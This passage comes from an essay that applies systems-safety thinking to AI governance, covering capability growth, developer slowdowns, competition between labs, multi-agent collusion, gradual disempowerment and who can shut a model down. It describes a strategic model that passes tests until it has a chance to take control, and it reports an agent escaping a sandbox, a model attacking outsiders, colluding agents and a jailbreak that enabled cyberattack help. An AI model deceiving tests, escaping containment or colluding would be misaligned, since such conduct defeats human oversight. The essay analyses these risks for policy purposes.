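Their argument depends on how much the strong AI differs from the weak one. If the strong AI were the same system running faster, good results from the weak one would be strong evidence of how it would behave. But the strong AI would be able to take control, which the weak one could not, and no earlier test could show what it would do with a real opportunity. A model that behaved strategically might also pass every test until it had that opportunity.

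A common reply is that abilities grow gradually, so people will learn from smaller failures first. For example, they can learn from an AI's clumsy attempt to escape its restrictions because everyone survives it. Some events of 2026 support this. Anthropic added a new kind of test after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when one of its agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

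Oversight that relies on warnings can prevent a catastrophe only if a warning comes and people act on it in time. If a survivable warning comes before 90% of potential catastrophes, and people respond correctly to 80% of those warnings, they prevent 72% of the catastrophes and the other 28% still happen. The open valve at Davis-Besse was an excellent warning, but it did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

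The reply gives a good reason to investigate every small failure thoroughly. It does not completely answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because at some point developers would still have to rely on their methods when a failure could be permanent.

### How fast models improve

The time available for learning depends partly on how quickly AI improves. METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR (2026) estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and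 2025.

If horizons double every *d* months and an institution takes *t* months to respond, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) before the response takes effect. The table applies this formula to some real processes.

| Process | Months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter between risk summaries under California's SB 53 | 3 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
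| Investigation of the loss of Columbia | 7 | 3.8 times | 2 times |
| US grounding of the 737 MAX | 20 | 47 times | 7 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 | 1,800 times | 48 times |

The largest figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But slow lawmaking is already a problem. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Legislators can reduce this lag by writing rules that apply to new models automatically. For example, the Act's threshold for training computation covers any new model that exceeds it, without another vote.

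A model's danger does not rise in proportion to its time horizon, and the measure has weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

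*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error of that size would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about four months, which matters much less to a slow institution than the doubling time does.

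A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would give institutions about 18 extra months. But Naam finds the gap is widening, so the extra time could be considerably longer.

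METR's newer tests also include tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI research may now be in a reinforcing loop, in which better models help researchers build better models sooner. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The range is wide, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

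OpenAI's data show a similar change. The company measured 13 of its models on log-perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test material came from OpenAI's own code, so the models may have improved less on other kinds of text.

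### Attempts to slow down

If institutions can't respond faster, developers could slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He rejects a complete pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the adjustable values a thief would need to copy it. He says no incident prompted the delay, and calls it very substantial in a race where leading US companies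 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the six-week delay to the large training run will have little effect on the pace of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model estimates it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which the group considers slightly too low. The effect is small probably because other research continues during the delay, so the run can use methods improved over those six weeks.

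The group expects more from waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to develop more capable ones. The table shows the group's median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

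Unlike a single late start, a waiting period interrupts the reinforcing loop each time a company builds a better model. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They come from a simulation with wide uncertainty, run by people who want a much longer slowdown. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so the United States would need an agreement with China.

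The delay may also achieve more than the figure of 2 to 3 days suggests. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its weights, the next model will be harder to steal, no matter how soon its rivals catch up. But 2 to 3 days make no difference to a legislature or a hospital that is trying to prepare.

OpenAI has proposed limits on capability instead of delays. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". It would base the first threshold on people's ability to keep monitoring the models.

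The last idea is promising because it ties the limit to the overseers' ability as well as the model's. Perplexity is a less obvious choice, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not what the model does with its permissions. The proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, and what would happen if one did not. In Leveson's terms, it has a goal and a possible sensor but no controller with the authority to act.

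### Whether institutions set the pace

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed at which AI changes society is limited more by people and organisations than by AI's capabilities. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. The paper builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

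They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is necessary because results from one generation of models may not hold for the next. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, and they regard alignment as only one of many defences.

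This argument is persuasive for benefits and harms that have to pass through a hospital, a court or a cautious employer. A hospital that takes two years to approve an agent gives its staff and regulators two years to study it. The argument is weaker where nobody has to wait for permission. A criminal can use a new model for a cyberattack the day it becomes available, and an AI company can use one in its own research before the public has heard of it. METR found the acceleration in that kind of setting. The habits that delay a hospital's use of AI can also delay a regulator's response to it.

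Kapoor and colleagues therefore seem right to emphasize resilience, even if they are wrong about the pace. Backups that work without AI, for instance, are useful whether a dangerous failure comes in one year or in twenty.

Bloomfield and Rushby went further and dismissed artificial general intelligence as remote, because they considered the technology of 2025 far from "real intelligence". The growth in time horizons and the acceleration at Anthropic are strong evidence against this. The weak results on judgement are a reason to doubt that general intelligence is imminent, but they no longer justify planning as if it were remote.

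Bloomfield and Rushby also argued that regulators should concentrate on systems only a little more powerful than those of 2025, acting together with people. This argument has held up better, since the incidents of 2026 showed that such systems can already do harm. They observed that humanity's power comes more from cooperation, society and culture than from individual intelligence. This is a fair point about a single model, but it is less reassuring when thousands of copies can divide up work and share results.

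They also accepted that existential threats would demand very high assurance even at a low probability. In their view, the response would come from outside the AI system, through what they call "coordinated destructive resistance". People would have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and destroy enough equipment while they still could. Governments that want to rely on this response would have to decide beforehand who can order it, and rehearse it to find out how long it takes.

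## Where the system ends and who controls it

Most of the AI analyses described so far leave governments outside the system boundary. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around a single developer, so they could examine its code reviewers and safety team but not its rivals. With a different boundary, they would have identified different hazards.

### Four boundaries

Suppose a developer makes a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and a hospital uses it to defend its network. The table shows four places to draw the system's boundary.

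| Boundary | A hazard that appears | A hazard that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It attacks computers it has no permission to touch | Hospital staff approve its actions without reading them |
| The deployment | Hospital staff approve its actions without reading them | A thief copies the model from the developer |
| The developer | A thief copies the model from the developer | The hospital can no longer run its network without the model |
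| Society | Rival developers cut their testing to keep up | One reviewer at one hospital gets 200 requests a day |

Widening the boundary of an analysis brings in more hazards but loses detail. An analysis that covers only the developer leaves out the hospital using the system, while an analysis of a whole society can't represent every tired reviewer. Somebody therefore has to do several analyses with different boundaries and check what passes between them.

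What counts as a loss also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Carlucci and colleagues list six outcomes that a developer's stakeholders would find unacceptable, including the loss of intellectual property. They note that the theft of a model, which is such a loss for the developer, could also be a liability for society because the model might then spread without control. For society, though, the theft is only a contributing cause of loss, since someone still has to use the stolen model to do harm. Carlucci and colleagues kept to the developer's view because they thought mixing it with society's would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements.

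That is a sensible choice for one study, but a developer that makes the same choice may spend too little on security. Suppose a theft has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost the developer £1 billion and everyone else £50 billion. Security that halves the chance costs £20 million a year. It saves the developer an average of £5 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. But the average saving for the developer and everyone else combined is £255 million a year.

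### Competition between developers

A developer's safety team can treat a rival's release date as engineers at a nuclear power station treat the wind, as something to allow for but not to change. With both companies inside the boundary, the release dates form a reinforcing loop:

1. Company A releases a better model.
2. Customers and investors move to A.
3. Company B shortens its testing to release its next model sooner.
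4. Customers and investors move to B.
5. A shortens its own testing, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose company A tests its first model for 12 weeks, and then A and its rival take turns releasing models, each testing for 10% less time than the other just did. After ten cuts, testing lasts 12 × 0.9^10, or about 4 weeks, though neither company decided that 4 weeks was enough.

Developers feel this competitive pressure. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because the leading companies are so close together. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that when a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, American investors and executives complained that it gave rivals time to catch up.

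There is less evidence that the pressure shortens testing. Anthropic delayed its training run anyway, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so companies can resist the loop at least some of the time. To measure the loop's strength, researchers would need to know how long each developer tested each model, and whether testing got shorter after a rival's release.

Fear of an accident should act as a balancing loop, because customers may leave a company whose model does serious harm. But a careful company remains exposed to everyone else's mistakes. Adam Gleave of the research firm FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). The careful company still bears the full cost of its own precautions.

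### Agents that interact

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes three ways groups of AI agents can cause harm. Agents that share a goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude when people want them to compete.

Very simple programs have already produced such effects. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than $1 million for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller did not have the book and would have to buy a copy if someone ordered it. A test of either program alone would have found nothing wrong, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each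 round, and one price eventually passed $23 million.

The evidence for collusion is better. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in their pricing, so the result is less certain than it would be with direct records.

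Both cases involve narrow programs. The evidence on agents built from language models comes mostly from experiments and simulations, so it is hard to say how often the same problems will occur in ordinary business. Safety methods for these agents are also undeveloped, since the framework by Barrett and colleagues does not yet fully cover interacting agents or systems with no single controller.

### Gradual loss of influence

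People could also lose control gradually. Barrett and colleagues cite a distinction between decisive loss of control, which is a quick and open takeover, and accumulative loss, in which weaknesses build up until something triggers a collapse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed the idea of accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In the paper's scenario, harms such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and lost trust make a society so fragile that it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

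*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over institutions without a triggering event. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them. The losses can reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need many workers can still lobby the governments that regulate them. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system deceives anyone and each decision to replace a person is reasonable.

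Neither argument has been tested directly, because no society has replaced most of its workers with AI. The closest evidence comes from countries that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But in a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil generally made them more authoritarian.

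Pensioners are a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument. Most no longer work, but politicians compete for their support because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that people run the elections, courts and police that make those votes count, and that AI could replace these people too. The disagreement is about whether legal rights can protect people who have lost their economic importance. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody can yet say how strong it is or how quickly it would take effect.

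### Who can ground a model

After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States followed two days later. No world regulator can ground an aircraft type. National regulators can manage without one because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and each country controls its own runways.

Nobody can take every AI model out of use. The nearest case so far began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, that could make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Maldonado reports that the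 department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to about 100 approved US institutions.

The order worked quickly, but it was a poor substitute for grounding. The shutdown was worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. If it could have, Americans could have kept using a model that the government considered dangerous. The order also probably depended on remote use of a model counting as an export, which Rozenshtein doubts.

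The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a serious weakness. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Maldonado, the government presented its evidence orally and never published what had triggered the order or what would satisfy it. By contrast, when US regulators let the 737 MAX fly again, they published the changes that every aircraft needed.

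The European Union has a power that looks more like grounding an aircraft. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission prepared to use its enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but says it will try discussions with developers first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes recall as the most extreme of these measures. A recall applies only to the European market, so the model could stay in use elsewhere.

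In the United States, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress began. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

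For now, US policy relies mainly on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as self-regulation. The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

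Auditors also need someone who can act on their findings. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that Congress create a review body and a narrow emergency power that requires written reasons, has strict time limits and is subject to court review. Such a power would have addressed most of the complaints about the June order.

Even a well-designed power would have gaps. Maldonado notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose developer has published its adjustable values so that anyone can run a copy. Unlike an aircraft, which needs a runway, a downloaded model needs only enough computers to run it. Regulators would therefore have to check an open-weight model before its release. They also have little control over models hosted abroad.

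### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement to fill part of this gap. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
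- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

In early December the compact was still only an aim. The UK AI Security Institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit of major economies in Miami that month. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027.

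The guardrails describe the feedback that a top-level controller would need, but they don't identify the controller. The G20 cannot fill that role. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) explains that the group cannot compel anyone, although governments often cite its agreed wording when they act at home.

The United States opposes new international bodies for AI, and in September it asked the other G20 members not to create any. In a statement that month, G20 ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. In November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs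 the support of both countries.

An international agreement could still be useful without a world regulator. ICAO sets common standards for aviation, and national authorities enforce them. If the new AI standards specified what evidence should lead to a shutdown, each government could apply them under its own law. But this works only where the law gives someone the power to order a shutdown. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law.

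### Who chooses the boundary

People have tried to govern whole societies with systems methods before. In the mid-1960s, California hired four aerospace companies to study crime, waste, transport and the state's handling of information, hoping that methods from missile programmes would work on public problems. Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, harshly criticised this work and similar projects in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972).

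Hoos argued that the companies' success with weapons had given them unearned authority in other fields. A missile programme has a customer who can say what the missile must do, whereas citizens disagree about what a welfare system or a prison is for. Analysts tended to deal with this disagreement by considering only what they could measure. Their diagrams and calculations made political choices look like technical ones.

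STPA avoids some of this because it produces requirements rather than reducing everything to one number. But it still starts with an agreed list of losses. Almost everyone would accept the same list for a train door, but with AI, one person may count the loss of millions of jobs as a disaster and another as progress. Drawing a control diagram can't settle that disagreement.

The Swiss planner Werner Ulrich turned the problem into a set of questions in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). Ulrich argued that every plan depends on boundary judgements about whose interests count, who has the power to decide, whose knowledge is relevant, and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. He thought planners should answer each question twice, first as things are and then as they ought to be, so that others can challenge the difference.

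The Dutch childcare benefit scandal shows why it matters who decides which losses to list. Officials who wanted to stop fraud had an obvious reason to list undetected fraud. The families would have put false accusations at the top, but they had no part in drawing up the list. Similarly, AISI's test affected the programmer whose project Mythos 5 attacked, but the programmer had no say in it.

Ulrich's questions reveal a disagreement without resolving it. They are also harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a new road, because the model could affect almost everyone. A developer can consult some of those people, but elected governments should choose which losses a society will accept.

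### If the whole system is to blame

Another objection is that attributing an accident to many causes gives everyone an excuse. An executive can blame the market, an engineer can blame the deadline, and a regulator can blame the law.

After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, British prosecutors charged the ferry company with manslaughter. Many people had contributed to the disaster, but the law required prosecutors to prove that at least one person senior enough to represent the company was guilty of manslaughter. They couldn't, and the trial collapsed in 1990.

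Parliament eventually changed the law, and since 2008 British courts have been able to convict a company of corporate manslaughter if the way the company organised its work caused a death and grossly breached its duty of care, and if senior managers played a substantial part in the breach. A systems explanation can therefore support a finding of guilt if the law recognises failures of organisation.

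Leveson responds by assigning each safety constraint to a named controller before anything goes wrong. In the hospital example, the head of IT could be responsible for the agent's permissions, a senior manager at the developer for pausing a faulty model, and a regulator for checking that the pause works. After an accident, investigators can ask whether each had the information and authority to do their job. A controller who had both and did nothing is to blame, but if the controller had neither, whoever designed the job is to blame. This is another reason it matters that public documents name no one who can pause a model, as Carlucci and colleagues found.

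Meadows instead suggests looking for the places where a change would do the most good, whoever caused the problem. In *Thinking in Systems*, she ranks twelve of them. Adjusting numbers such as taxes and standards comes near the bottom, while changing who gets information, what the rules are and what the system is for comes much higher. In one of her examples, a group of Dutch houses were alike except that some had the electricity meter in the basement and others had it in the front hall. The households that could see the meter used about a third less electricity. Meadows based the ranking on experience and called it tentative, so it is better used as a list of places to look than as a law.

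She also thought that slowing a reinforcing loop usually does more than strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it. In the example of the two developers, publishing how long each model was tested would let customers see the cuts, which might discourage the developers from making them. A required minimum of 8 weeks of testing would stop the decline at the fourth cut. But only someone with authority over both companies could enforce the minimum, and if one company is American and the other Chinese, no one has that authority.
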